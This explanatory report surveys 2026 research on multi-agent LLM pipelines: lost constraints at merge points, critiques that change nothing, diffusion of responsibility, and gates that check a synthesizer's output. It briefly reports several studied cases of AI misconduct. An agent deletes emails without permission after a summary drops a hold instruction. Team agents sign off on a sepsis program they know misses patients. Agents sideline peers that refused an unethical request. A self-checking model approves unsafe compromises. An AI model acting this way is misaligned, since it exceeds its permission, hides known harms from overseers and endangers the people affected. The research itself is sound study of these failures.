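### Anthropic's version and the single reader

The models in HiddenBench are now old, but Anthropic ran a similar test on newer ones for its August 2026 report. Groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted, in scenarios such as hiring someone or buying a property. Anthropic ran 400 episodes for each model and counted how often the better option won a majority.

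Groups of Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models succeeded only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than chance between the two options. After discussion, most of these groups chose the option that the shared facts favoured. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, whichever model it was.

Anthropic tested only its own models. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiments, notes that Anthropic published them as a blog post, with no formal paper, appendix or code, and that such staged tests show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real use.

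The single agent's near-perfect score supports giving all the evidence to one model. A group can lose a fact if the model that has it fails to mention it or if the others fail to act on it. A single model avoids both problems. The result therefore favors pipelines with a synthesizer over those in which models talk until they agree, provided that the synthesizer receives the evidence itself.

The single agent in these tests read a list of facts, with no one arguing for either option, whereas most synthesizers read finished opinions, whose writers have already decided what matters. In the evacuation task, an agent that recommends West City for its hotels might well leave out the height of the river, since it has no reason to expect a flood. If all four agents wrote recommendations like that, the synthesizer would receive four arguments for the wrong place and few of the facts against it. Neither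 Anthropic nor Li and colleagues tested this arrangement. A test could give one model the four agents' written recommendations and compare its choices with those of a model that read the facts.

The general judge in Yang and colleagues' tests did read finished opinions. When one opinion was right and the vote was wrong, the judge chose the right answer only about half the time, and it overturned many answers that the vote had got right. The judge was a small model and the questions weren't hidden-profile tasks, so a current synthesizer might do much better. Still, the result suggests that a model that handles raw facts almost perfectly may not handle opinions as well.

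For the firm's contract, the program can simply include the contract in the synthesizer's prompt along with the three reviews. The problem is harder to fix when each proposer has searched the web and found different sources. In that case, the program could adopt the most successful change in HiddenBench and require every proposer to list what it found before recommending anything. The lists would make the synthesizer's input longer, but they would include facts that the proposers treated as minor.

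## Tracing which constraints and ideas survive the merge

A synthesizer can receive every relevant fact and still omit some from its answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers put a recognizable item in one agent's message and look for it in what other agents write later.

### Marked strings in chains and at merge points

*AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 tasks in software engineering, data engineering and DevOps (deploying and running software). The tasks test groups of two to six agents for four kinds of failure: breaking a rule under peer pressure, spreading a false belief, leaking private information from one task to the next, and losing information. In the 232 tasks on losing information, an agent at the start of the pipeline is given a made-up identifier that stands for some requirement, and a program searches the later agents' messages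 for that exact string.

In a chain, each agent reads one predecessor's message and writes one for its successor. At a merge point, an agent reads messages from two or more others and writes a single text, as a synthesizer does. The benchmark scores how far the marker travels:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\text{deepest layer where the marker appears}}{\text{deepest layer in the pipeline}}$$

Mazumder and colleagues also counted losses link by link, recording a loss when the sending agent's message contained the marker and the receiving agent's didn't.

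| Model | Survival, chain | Survival, merge | Loss per link, chain | Loss per link, merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 75.9% | 49.4% | 16% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 83.9% | 64.4% | 8% | 27% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 3% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3% | 20.7% | 40% | 65% |

Links in merge pipelines lost the marker at 1.6 to 5.0 times the rate of links in chains. Qwen, the best of the four models, had the highest ratio because its chains lost almost no markers. That ratio is based on about three lost markers in chains and ten in merge pipelines. Llama had the lowest ratio but the largest increase in percentage points.

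GPT 4.1 mini's survival rate of about 50% measures how deep its marker got on average. The marker reached the last layer in 20 of the 45 merge tasks.

The difference in survival between chains and merges goes in the same direction for all four models, but the evidence that merging causes it is weaker than it looks in the table. For GPT 4.1 mini, the difference just misses statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.058). The models also worked on the same tasks, so their results aren't independent. Each task was written for only one layout, and although Mazumder and colleagues balanced the layouts by subject and difficulty, they never ran the same task as both a chain and a merge.

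They explain the losses as a synthesis bottleneck, in which an agent weighing competing inputs discards a requirement that only one of them contains. If so, one might expect more inputs to cause more losses, but survival was almost unrelated to the average number of inputs (a correlation of −0.07). That isn't strong evidence against the explanation, since the groups were small and the number of inputs can't have varied much.

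Across the four models, 90 runs with a merge point lost the marker before the end, and the logs show where. In 47 of them, at least one message entering the merge contained the marker, but the merged text didn't. In another 21, the marker survived the merge and a later agent dropped it. In the remaining 22, the marker never reached the merge, almost always because the agent that started with it hadn't included it in any message.

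A better synthesizer can't fix that last group. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, found the same gap in a system that diagnoses computer faults by dividing each investigation among several workers. Workers didn't have to pass on their findings, and 98 of the 554 workers across a series of runs passed on nothing. The stage that wrote the verdict couldn't distinguish a worker that had found nothing from one that hadn't reported what it found.

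### A complete plan without its retention rule

In one of the 47 merge losses, an agent running on GPT 4.1 mini had to write an implementation plan for a data system from three other agents' messages. One message contained the marker DATA-POLICY-RTN97DAYS-PII500MS, which meant that the system must keep raw data for 97 days and replace personal details with coded values.

The merged plan covers how data enters the system, how to deploy it on Amazon's cloud and how heavily to load the processors, but it omits the retention period and the privacy requirement. An engineer could build the system from this plan without noticing that they are missing, because nothing else in the plan depends on them.

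The other published example had only two inputs. One contained a marker, labelled a "Critical Security Constraint", that required all container images (packaged software, ready to run) to come from an approved private registry. The merged text was a full deployment file with settings for copies, updates and resource limits, but it didn't restrict where the images came from. So a prominent warning label doesn't guarantee that the synthesizer will keep the rule.

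These agents had different jobs, whereas proposers usually all answer the same question. A synthesizer that reads three replies to one question may more easily identify an item that only one of them contains, but it may also be more likely to treat that item as an outlier. The benchmark can't show which effect is stronger, and its models are small or old by current standards.

### Lost wording or lost meaning

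This method can count a constraint as lost when its exact string disappears but its meaning survives. For example, a synthesizer writing for people might reasonably replace a code like RTN97DAYS with "delete raw data after 97 days".

Mazumder and colleagues checked whether paraphrase could explain any of the 47 merge losses. They found none of the identifier's words in the merged text in any case. Some of its three-letter sequences appeared in 44 cases, but on inspection these came from ordinary words such as "deploy" and "registry". They conclude that the markers had disappeared rather than been paraphrased.

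The audit doesn't support that conclusion. A good paraphrase of the retention rule may share no words with its identifier. The zeros are also suspicious, because "registry" is a word in the second example's identifier and, according to the audit, appeared in ordinary deployment text. The most likely explanation is that the program treated each hyphenated identifier as one word, in which case the audit only repeated the original search. The paper acknowledges elsewhere that its score can miss heavily reworded information and that comparing meanings would add confidence.

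The objection fails for the two published examples, because the paper describes the merged texts and the requirements themselves are missing. In the other 45 losses, the meaning may or may not have survived. Paraphrase can also remove a marker in a chain, so it doesn't necessarily explain the difference between the layouts. But an agent combining several messages probably rewrites more than an agent passing on a single message, so some of the difference could still come from rewording.

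A fairer test is whether a reader could still recover the rule. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) applies this test to summaries of coding sessions, using a model to judge whether each of 269 human-checked requirements is "recoverable in substance" from the summary. It found only three that the summary contradicted, so dropped rules seldom leave a contradiction that might alert a reader.

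Meaning-based tests can still find heavy losses. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems that replace a long conversation with a summary so that the model has room to continue. They added side constraints to the conversations, which are instructions that limit how a model does a task without changing its goal, such as showing the user a draft before sending any email. A judge model then checked whether the summary kept each constraint's meaning. On average, the summarizing methods kept 17% of the constraints.

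That figure comes from one text of about 100,000 tokens, not from several short replies. On one dataset, retention reached roughly 90% when the text was 10,000 tokens long. Three contract reviews are closer to the shorter length, so 17% would be far too pessimistic for the firm. But the firm's merge may lose constraints for the same reason. A summary is meant to preserve the task, and the task still makes sense without the constraint, just as the data plan did without its retention rule.

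### Which ideas a council keeps

Markers work well for tracing rules and identifiers, but people often use several models to get ideas. In *LLM councils show groupthink*, an essay in the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, Krishnan (2026) traced ideas through three ways of combining replies. The test used sixteen open-ended prompts, eight on strategy and eight writing tasks.

Several models first answered each prompt separately. In the blended version, a fourth model read the answers and wrote the final one. The peer-review version followed the LLM Council design, in which the models review each other's answers before a chairman writes the final one. In the last version, a picker chose one answer and returned it unchanged.

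Claude Sonnet then split each answer into separate ideas, such as a mechanism, a risk or an image, and Krishnan grouped those that meant the same thing. Ideas found in only one answer counted as single-model ideas, and the rest counted as shared. Two model judges rated the ideas without information about which model had produced them or whether a final answer had kept them. The results cover only ideas the judges rated as useful, non-obvious and worth keeping.

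| Method | Good single-model ideas kept | Good shared ideas kept |
|---|---|---|
| Blending | 22% | Not stated |
| Peer review | 24% | About a third |
| Picking one answer | 37% | 24% |

Blending and peer review each lost about three quarters of the good ideas that only one model had. One lost idea was a plan to recover damaged customer data by asking users to confirm suspect details, such as a shipping address, at their next login. Another was the argument that risks a company has logged but not acted on are more dangerous than unknown ones, because they create a false sense of control.

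The picker kept 37% of single-model ideas, only slightly more than the third that a random choice would keep if the three answers contained equal numbers of them. The result is better evidence of how much the other two methods lose than of the picker's judgment.

Peer review kept shared ideas about one and a half times as often as single-model ones. Krishnan compares this to the tendency of human groups to discuss what several members already know, which the hidden-profile test was designed to expose. The difference could arise without any bias against unusual ideas. Suppose each model has a 40% chance of mentioning a given point from its own answer when it writes its reviews. A point made by only one model then has a 40% chance of appearing in the reviews, while a point made by all three has a $1 - 0.6^3$, or about 78%, chance. The chairman, who reads the answers and reviews together, sees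 the shared point more often and with more apparent support.

The reviewers may also share preferences. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller (2026) had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine learning conferences. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Even combined, the models missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. Their judgments moved together through discussion and the final decision, and their shared errors persisted. Mueller tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions against conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

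Krishnan's percentages are rough. They come from only sixteen prompts, the essay notes that there were few shared ideas, and no person rated the ideas. The gap between 22% and 24% is too small to be meaningful with so little data. The picker's 24% is also hard to explain. With three answers, a shared idea appears in at least two, so a random pick should keep at least two thirds of shared ideas. Either there were so few shared ideas that the figure mostly reflects chance, or the matching step often missed ideas that were present. If matching was the problem, all three methods probably kept more than the table shows. *Why one AI is better than four #598* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) repeats the finding that about a quarter survived, but Azhar and Warren worked on it with Krishnan, so it isn't independent confirmation.

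Length also complicates the comparison, because a blended answer about as long as one of the originals can't contain all the ideas from three. Krishnan found that the merged versions usually read better and seemed calmer and more complete, and some readers would accept losing some ideas in exchange.

### Legitimate compression and harmful omission

Every final text must leave something out. If the firm's three reviewers all comment on the contract's formatting, the synthesizer should probably drop those comments, and it needs to state a shared recommendation only once. But an omission is harmful if the missing item would have changed the reader's decision.

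By that test, Krishnan's lost ideas differ greatly in importance. One was a detail in a story about people living in an abandoned mall, who prized old scent cartridges. The story is less vivid without it, but nobody acts differently. The login idea could change how a company recovers its data. The 97-day rule sets when a system may delete its records, so omitting it is harmful even if the rest of the plan is excellent.

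Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, used this test to measure how often summaries change a model's decisions. A model read 300 quarterly company filings and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, judged whether each outlook was bearish, neutral or bullish, then did the same with a summary of each document. The flip rate is the share of documents for which the two decisions differ. Models don't always repeat their own decisions, so Lee and colleagues also had them read the originals twice. Rereading changed 7.0% of decisions on the filings, while summaries written by GPT-5.4-mini with an ordinary prompt changed 31.5%.

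The summaries were often factually sound, but their main fault was keeping headline results and dropping the qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and offsetting facts made up 25% of the facts in the filings but 9% of those in the summaries. When Lee and colleagues restored the missing qualifications to summaries that had changed a decision, the decision changed back in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of routine or random facts changed it back in 16 to 19%, so the qualifications mattered more than the extra length.

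Combining summaries from two models lowered the flip rate from 31.5% to 25.6% on filings and from 24.9% to 21.7% on calls. Asking a single model to keep the qualifications did better on filings, at 21.2%, and about as well on calls. The lowest rates, 19.5% on filings and 19.9% on calls, came from an agent that compared two such summaries with the source and chose one. In early trials the agent could also edit the text, but its edits tended to damage the qualifications, so Lee and colleagues limited it to choosing. These summaries were about 4% as long as their sources. A synthesizer working from three short replies cuts far less, so it should change fewer decisions.

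The side-constraint study shows that dropping an instruction from a summary can change what an agent does. An agent had to suggest emails for deletion under the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". It deleted nothing in 100 sessions while it still had the full conversation. After the system replaced the conversation with a summary, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and the summary had dropped the instruction in 28 of those. The instruction was missing from 75 summaries in all, but in most of those sessions the agent still didn't delete emails without permission. Losing a rule raises the risk of a bad action, but a developer who looks only at outcomes will miss most of the losses. Repeating the instruction after the summary cut the number of sessions with deletions to 13.

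Whether a loss does harm also depends on whether the reader can get the information another way. In the fault-diagnosis system, Sehgal and colleagues deliberately cut off the ends of long tool results. The agent still named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs, compared with 14 of 15 without the cuts, because the process also appeared in other results. With the most damaging version of the cuts, the agent made 43% more tool calls. On a recording from a live system, where the fault was less conspicuous, it succeeded in none of five runs with the cuts and three of six without them.

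If several proposers share an idea, the synthesizer can drop one copy and keep another. Only C warned about clause 14, so dropping that copy loses the warning, unless the synthesizer also has the contract and flags the clause itself. The firm's manager sees only the final answer and has no other source for the warning.

Model judges are poor at finding harmful omissions by reading. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on clinical notes with planted faults. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions, where 0.5 is chance. The best design reached only 0.68 when the missing fact was critical.

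*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) instead replaces one fact in the source and measures whether the same summary becomes less likely under the model. If the likelihood hardly changes, the summary probably doesn't depend on that fact. This test can show that C's warning had no effect on the final text, but not whether the warning mattered to the firm. To find that out, someone has to put the warning back and see whether the decision to sign changes.

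Restoring omitted items one at a time can give the wrong answer. In the evacuation task, a summary might omit both the height of the river and the coming release of water from the dam. The bridge looks usable if only one of these facts is restored, so each omission would seem harmless, but the two facts together rule out the route. A developer therefore has to restore related items together, as Lee and colleagues did with the qualifications.

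## Measurements of correct critiques that change nothing

An objection that survives the merge, such as C's warning about clause 14, helps the firm only if it changes the recommendation. The MAST counts were weak evidence of how often systems disregard a correct objection. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this directly on 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems in *Precise but Uncoupled*. Their group, led from Argonne National Laboratory, is separate from the one that built AgentAuditor.

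### A chain and a discussion

The Argonne group compared two main designs, using OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for every role. In the first, a chain, a planner outlines an approach, an executor writes the answer and a reviewer criticizes it. The reviewer can approve the answer or send it back, but only the executor can edit it. The criticism appears in a separate "advice" field of the executor's prompt, and each attempt allows two rounds of review.

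In the second design, three peers discuss one shared answer. Each states its confidence, which the program uses to pick the next speaker. Once there is a current answer, any peer can approve it, reject it or propose a replacement. The program submits an answer only when all three approve it.

An evaluator that knows the correct answer then marks the submission. If the submission is wrong, the system gets a hint and up to two more attempts. The executor's role is similar to a synthesizer's because no later agent can rewrite its answer, although neither design merges several independent replies as a synthesizer does.

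### One critique, from warning to submission

Yang and colleagues measure three steps that a pass rate combines:

- *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's rejections in which the answer really was wrong.
- *Uptake* is the share of those correct rejections after which the next answer is different.
- *Repair* is the share of them after which the answer is right.

In one problem, the task was to find the largest starting value that keeps a certain sequence bounded. The correct answer is $1 + 2^{-2020}$, but the executor answered 1. The reviewer found an error in the proof and sent it back. This rejection raises the reviewer's precision because the answer was wrong. The executor then rewrote its argument and answered 1 again, so there was no uptake and no repair.

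The reviewer objected again, explaining that some starting values above 1 also work and proposing $\sqrt{1+2^{-2019}}$, but the program submitted 1 anyway. The published log has no further turn for the executor, so the two-round limit may have blocked this correction. The reviewer's value was also wrong, though only by about $2^{-4041}$. If the executor had adopted it, the study would have recorded uptake without repair. A critique counts as useful in these figures whenever the answer it rejects is wrong, even if its suggested correction is wrong too.

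In the discussion, a similar objection did change the answer. On another problem, the shared answer gave 1,024 as the largest possible result. One peer rejected it and proposed 1,022, and the program replaced the shared answer with the correction. The peers approved the new version, which was correct.

### Where the critiques were lost

| Measure | Chain | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections that were correct (precision) | 86.1% | 64.4% |
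| Wrong answers that the review caught | 75.4% | 87.2% |
| Correct rejections that changed the next answer (uptake) | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Correct rejections that led to a right answer (repair) | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers that survived a mistaken rejection | 92.1% | 70.8% |

The chain's reviewer was more precise than the discussion's, but two thirds of its correct rejections left the answer unchanged. On the harder problems, correct rejections still changed the answer 32% to 37% of the time in the chain, compared with 93% to 96% in the discussion.

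Low uptake explains only part of the difference in repair. The repair rate is the uptake rate multiplied by the share of changed answers that are right, which was 15.1% in the chain and 30.6% in the discussion:

$$0.336 \times 0.151 \approx 0.051, \qquad 0.935 \times 0.306 \approx 0.286.$$

If the executor had changed its answer as often as the discussion did, but its changes had still succeeded at their actual rate, the chain's repair rate would have risen to only about 14%. The discussion's changes were also more likely to succeed.

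The discussion changed answers more readily in response to criticism, so it also lost more right answers. The published rates imply that the chain's reviewer made about 850 mistaken rejections, which led the chain to abandon about 70 right answers. The peers in the discussion made about 2,900, which led them to abandon about 840. The discussion still had the larger net gain, because it corrected about 1,490 wrong answers, compared with about 270 for the chain.

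### A four-point gain and its price

The chain solved 85.2% of the problems and the discussion 89.2%. This gap is much smaller than the gap in repair, partly because many first answers were already right and both designs allowed another attempt after a failure. On the first submission alone, the chain scored 72.8% and the discussion 78.6%. Those figures are a better guide for the firm, which has no evaluator to detect a wrong contract review.

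The discussion used an average of 616,499 tokens per problem, 54% more than the chain's 400,351. That is about 5.4 million extra tokens for each additional problem it solved. A single model with the same three attempts solved 78.8% using 48,123 tokens. On the two easiest levels, neither group design beat the single model by more than about two points.

The discussion did need fewer calls to the evaluator, 1.35 per problem instead of 2.19. Yang and colleagues estimate that the discussion becomes cheaper than the chain per solved problem once one check costs as much as about 210,000 tokens. A laboratory test of a proposed answer could easily cost that much, but a quick automatic check would not.

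### Making the executor acknowledge the critique

A developer might try to fix low uptake by requiring the writer to address every objection. Yang and colleagues tested this by making the executor open its reply with a sentence beginning "I acknowledge that the reviewer noted". Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 82.5%, and uptake roughly halved, to 17.5% according to the paper's main text or 20.0% according to its appendix. The executor could satisfy the instruction with that one sentence and keep its answer. Similarly, a synthesizer could write that one reviewer raised concerns about clause 14 and still recommend that the firm sign.

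Another version placed the critique beside the current answer in the executor's working context, instead of in a separate field. Accuracy rose to 86.3%, and the paper presents this as a partial remedy. However, the paper again gives two figures for uptake in different places, 22.7% and 24.7%, both higher than with forced acknowledgement but lower than in the original chain. Yang and colleagues suggest that this version solves more problems before they reach a useful review, so the cases used to measure uptake may be harder. If so, the gain in accuracy isn't clear evidence that the executor made more use of the reviewer's critiques.

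Giving the original chain more rounds of review also raised accuracy to 86.3%, but used about a third more tokens than moving the critique did.

### Other differences between the designs

The comparison between the chain and the discussion doesn't isolate one cause. The designs differ in their prompts, memory, number of rounds, who sees the current answer and who must approve it. Some of the discussion's uptake is also automatic, because the program replaces the shared answer when a peer's correction qualifies, while the chain's executor must decide to write something new.

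A smaller test with Google's Gemma 3 27B on 835 problems reversed the ranking. The chain solved 65.6%, a single model with repeated attempts 60.5%, and the discussion 58.7%. Yet the difference in uptake was even larger in relative terms, at 9.2% for the chain and 74.2% for the discussion. Repair was 0.9% for the chain and 17.4% for the discussion. High uptake therefore doesn't guarantee a more accurate system. The weaker peers may have led each other to abandon correct answers, but the paper doesn't report how often that happened with Gemma.

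Models can also fail to use corrections that are fully visible to them. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a helper with access to the correct answer explained a model's mistakes to it over up to ten attempts. The explanations were part of the model's own conversation, but every model tested, including Claude 3.7 and Llama 4, stopped improving before it reached the accuracy that the feedback should have allowed. On multiple-choice questions, the models often repeated the same one or two wrong options. These models are old now, so the result is mainly evidence that moving a critique into the writer's context doesn't ensure that the writer will use it.

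Changing an answer often fails to fix it. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) examined debates and self-reviews in fourteen combinations of model, benchmark and method. When a model changed its answer, the new one was wrong 53 to 94% of the time, depending on the combination. For gpt-oss-120b on hard mathematics, the figure was 73% in debate and 67% in self-review. Models mostly changed answers that were already wrong, so many changes replaced one wrong answer with another. On one set of competition problems, 84% of GPT-4.1's changes in debate gave a wrong answer, but its accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%.

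### Changing the reviewer and keeping the writer

The Argonne chain used one model in every role, so it doesn't show whether a different reviewer would have had more influence. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, kept the executor fixed and changed the reviewer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted 100 olympiad problems once each and got 52 right. Gemini itself, gpt-oss-20b and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B then each judged the same solutions. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Gemini received the solution and the critique and could revise once.

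| Result of each rejection | Gemini itself | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer became right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| **Final accuracy** | **58%** | **64%** | **52%** |

Gemini caught 85% of its own errors, more than gpt-oss-20b's 56%, but it also rejected 18 of its 52 correct answers. The 12-point gain from gpt-oss-20b was the only statistically significant gain, and the final scores with these two reviewers did not differ significantly. Llama accepted almost everything and changed no final answers, but it doubled token use.

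Tanveer points out that self-review looks safer than it was. The reviewer mistakenly rejected eighteen right answers, but only three became wrong because the executor kept the other fifteen. If all eighteen had become wrong, accuracy would have fallen to 43%. A developer who later makes the executor follow reviews more often could therefore cause more of the reviewer's mistakes to turn right answers into wrong ones.

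In self-review, when the reviewer rejected an answer, the executor changed 32 of 41 wrong answers (78%) but only 3 of 18 right ones (17%). A good final author should respond to criticism this selectively, although right answers may simply be easier for a model to reproduce.

With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, the executor changed 24 of 27 wrong answers (89%). The two studies used different models and selected different problems from the same collection, so their rates aren't strictly comparable. But uptake was 78 to 89% with a single writer, so the Argonne chain's 33.6% is unlikely to be the normal result of letting one model write the final answer.

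The title's claim about capability is harder to establish from three reviewers that differ in model family as well as strength. gpt-oss-20b may have rejected fewer right answers because its errors were less like Gemini's. Its reviews also hit a token limit on 16 problems, and Tanveer counted those reviews as approvals, so it may have caught more errors with a higher limit.

### When no agent owns the whole result

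Dividing the writing among several models, as these experiments might suggest, can create a different danger. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) found it in teams where each agent owned only part of the work. The study gave the same software task to one agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

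The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but on these data it could not do both. The researchers judged the team against the single agent's choice between the two goals. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but about 1 and 5 points with two less capable models.

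Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which an agent doesn't fix a problem in a team that it would fix if it worked alone. A model read the logs and recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it missed patients and tried to fix the problem. Some agents that noticed the problem said another agent should fix it, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some signed off without mentioning it.

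Across the five models, the single agent led by 24.1 points. This lead fell by 84%, to 3.9 points, after accounting for whether the agents tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The researchers didn't assign those behaviours at random, so the analysis doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of a 12.4-point gap.

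Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. It also didn't reliably help to tell every coder to take personal responsibility, or to require coders to report concerns to the manager, who could read the files but not edit them. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone and named one coder as safety lead, who was responsible for the complete program and could change any file.

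| Gain over the ordinary team | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead only | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety specification only | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| Both | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the sepsis task, a safety lead alone raised Mythos Preview's score by 79 points but did not raise Opus 4.1's. In a separate test on consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of Opus 4.1's team above the single agent's. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models.

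### One accountable author

A safety lead and a synthesizer both have power over the finished work, but the safety lead also has an explicit duty to test the whole product and fix what is wrong. The Argonne executor could change its answer at any time, but it could treat the reviewer's objection as optional. This difference suggests that the final author should have a specific duty, such as checking the recommendation against every serious risk in the contract, rather than just a general instruction to write a good answer.

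Giving one agent a leadership title may do little by itself. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, naming one agent chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference, and the games were poor either way.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) also provides a formal argument for a single author. Naumov and Tao call an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some point, it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffused when two or more agents are responsible. They prove that when agents act in turn and see all earlier moves, the only procedures that always avoid diffusion are "elected dictatorships", in which the process eventually gives one agent a free choice among all the options. With two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

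Under a strict unanimity rule, each of three peers could have blocked a wrong answer, so all three are responsible for it. The Argonne discussion used such a rule and was still more accurate than the chain when both ran on gpt-oss-120b. The theorem therefore helps a firm decide whom to hold to account, but not which design makes fewer mistakes. Srinivasan and colleagues also note that they measure a different kind of diffusion, one that concerns how agents behave rather than whom to blame.

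*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) shows that an elected dictatorship is also the only way to rule out responsibility gaps when agents have perfect information and choose between yes and no. This no longer holds when there is a third option, as there is for the firm, which can sign, refuse or ask to renegotiate.

Even a conscientious author can act only on the objections that reach it. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, simulated consulting firms in which one agent wrote the final proposal. When some agents refused to help with an unethical request, the others stopped emailing them and passed on contributions only from those still taking part. The writer then became less likely to refuse. With Opus 4.1, a single agent scored higher on ethics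 than the firms did. Refusals accounted for about 22% of that gap, and most of it remained even among proposals that did what the client asked.

In the firm's case, the program should send C's objection directly to the synthesizer rather than rely on A or B to pass it on. The synthesizer also needs the contract itself and an explicit instruction to resolve the objection before recommending signing. A critique log could record how it handled each objection, but the forced-acknowledgement result is a reason to check the recommendation as well as the log entry. None of these studies gave an instruction to resolve objections to a synthesizer that merges independent replies, so its effect there is still unmeasured.

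## Trials of checking the final text against its inputs

A developer can also check the synthesizer's text before the user sees it and withhold it if the inputs don't support it. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, built such a check, the Active Provenance Gate, for debates among several agents. If the text fails, the user gets a report of the disagreement instead.

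### From the debate record to a published text

The debates simulated a crisis committee with a fixed budget. Masłowski and Chudziak added shocks, such as contradictory sensor readings, to push the agents into deadlock. When a debate ends, the program takes five steps:

1. It freezes the record, which contains the public transcript, the documents the agents retrieved and the agents' private notes.
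2. The synthesizer, Gemini 3 Flash, drafts a text from the record. Its prompt asks for a consensus.
3. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, tests each sentence against the record and lists the unsupported ones.
4. If too few sentences pass, the program returns the unsupported ones to the synthesizer with an instruction to remove or neutralize them. It does this up to three times.
5. It publishes the text if enough sentences now pass. If not, it issues a "divergence report" that lists the unresolved claims and the sources that seem to conflict.

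The test in step 4 uses the support rate, which the paper calls provenance fidelity:

$$\text{support rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in C} A(c)}{|C|}$$

Here $C$ is the set of sentences in the text, and $A(c)$ is 1 if the record supports sentence $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. The program doesn't publish a text that scores below 0.95, even if the checking model approves it overall.

In a text of fewer than twenty sentences, this threshold requires every sentence to pass, because one failure in nineteen gives a pass rate of 0.947. A text of twenty sentences can have one failure, so the firm could receive a twenty-sentence answer that falsely claims all three reviewers recommend signing, even though the checker had flagged that sentence.

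Masłowski and Chudziak chose 0.95 after testing 0.77, 0.95 and 0.99 in ten runs each, which is very little data. For texts of fewer than twenty sentences, 0.95 and 0.99 set the same requirement.

### Results from 90 simulated debates

| Conflict in the debate | Support rate, first draft | Support rate after repair | Texts still below 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.288 | 0.617 | 75% |
| Low | 0.183 | 0.586 | 60% |

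Repair more than doubled the support rate, but most texts still failed, and on average they fell far short of passing. Every text that passed scored at least 0.95, so the failed ones must have averaged no more than about 0.51 under high conflict and 0.34 under low conflict.

The paper also gives an overall rejection rate of 63.3%. If that covers all 90 runs, the only counts that fit are 15 failures in 20 high-conflict runs and 42 failures in 70 low-conflict runs. With so few high-conflict runs, the difference between 75% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

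The first drafts had less support when there was less conflict, the opposite of what one would expect if the synthesizer's main fault were hiding disagreement. Perhaps many of the unsupported sentences were new proposals, such as a way to split the budget that no agent had suggested. A strict check would reject both a newly proposed compromise and a false report that everyone had accepted it, so the support rate doesn't distinguish between them.

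The synthesizer also had no way to report that the agents disagreed. Masłowski and Chudziak deliberately left that option out to imitate settings where people want a recommendation under time pressure. Letting the synthesizer report a deadlock might prevent many of these failures without a gate, but they didn't test this.

Gemini 3.1 Pro both chose the sentences to repair and scored the repaired text, so some of the gain may come from the synthesizer adapting to Gemini's judgments. Masłowski and Chudziak acknowledge this circularity and call for a comparison with human labels. They also note that the scenarios were synthetic and the shocks were written in advance.

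### When the writer and the checker are the same model

Masłowski and Chudziak also tried Gemini 3 Flash as both synthesizer and checker. It wrongly approved unsafe compromises 85.6% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same texts an average support rate of only 0.300.

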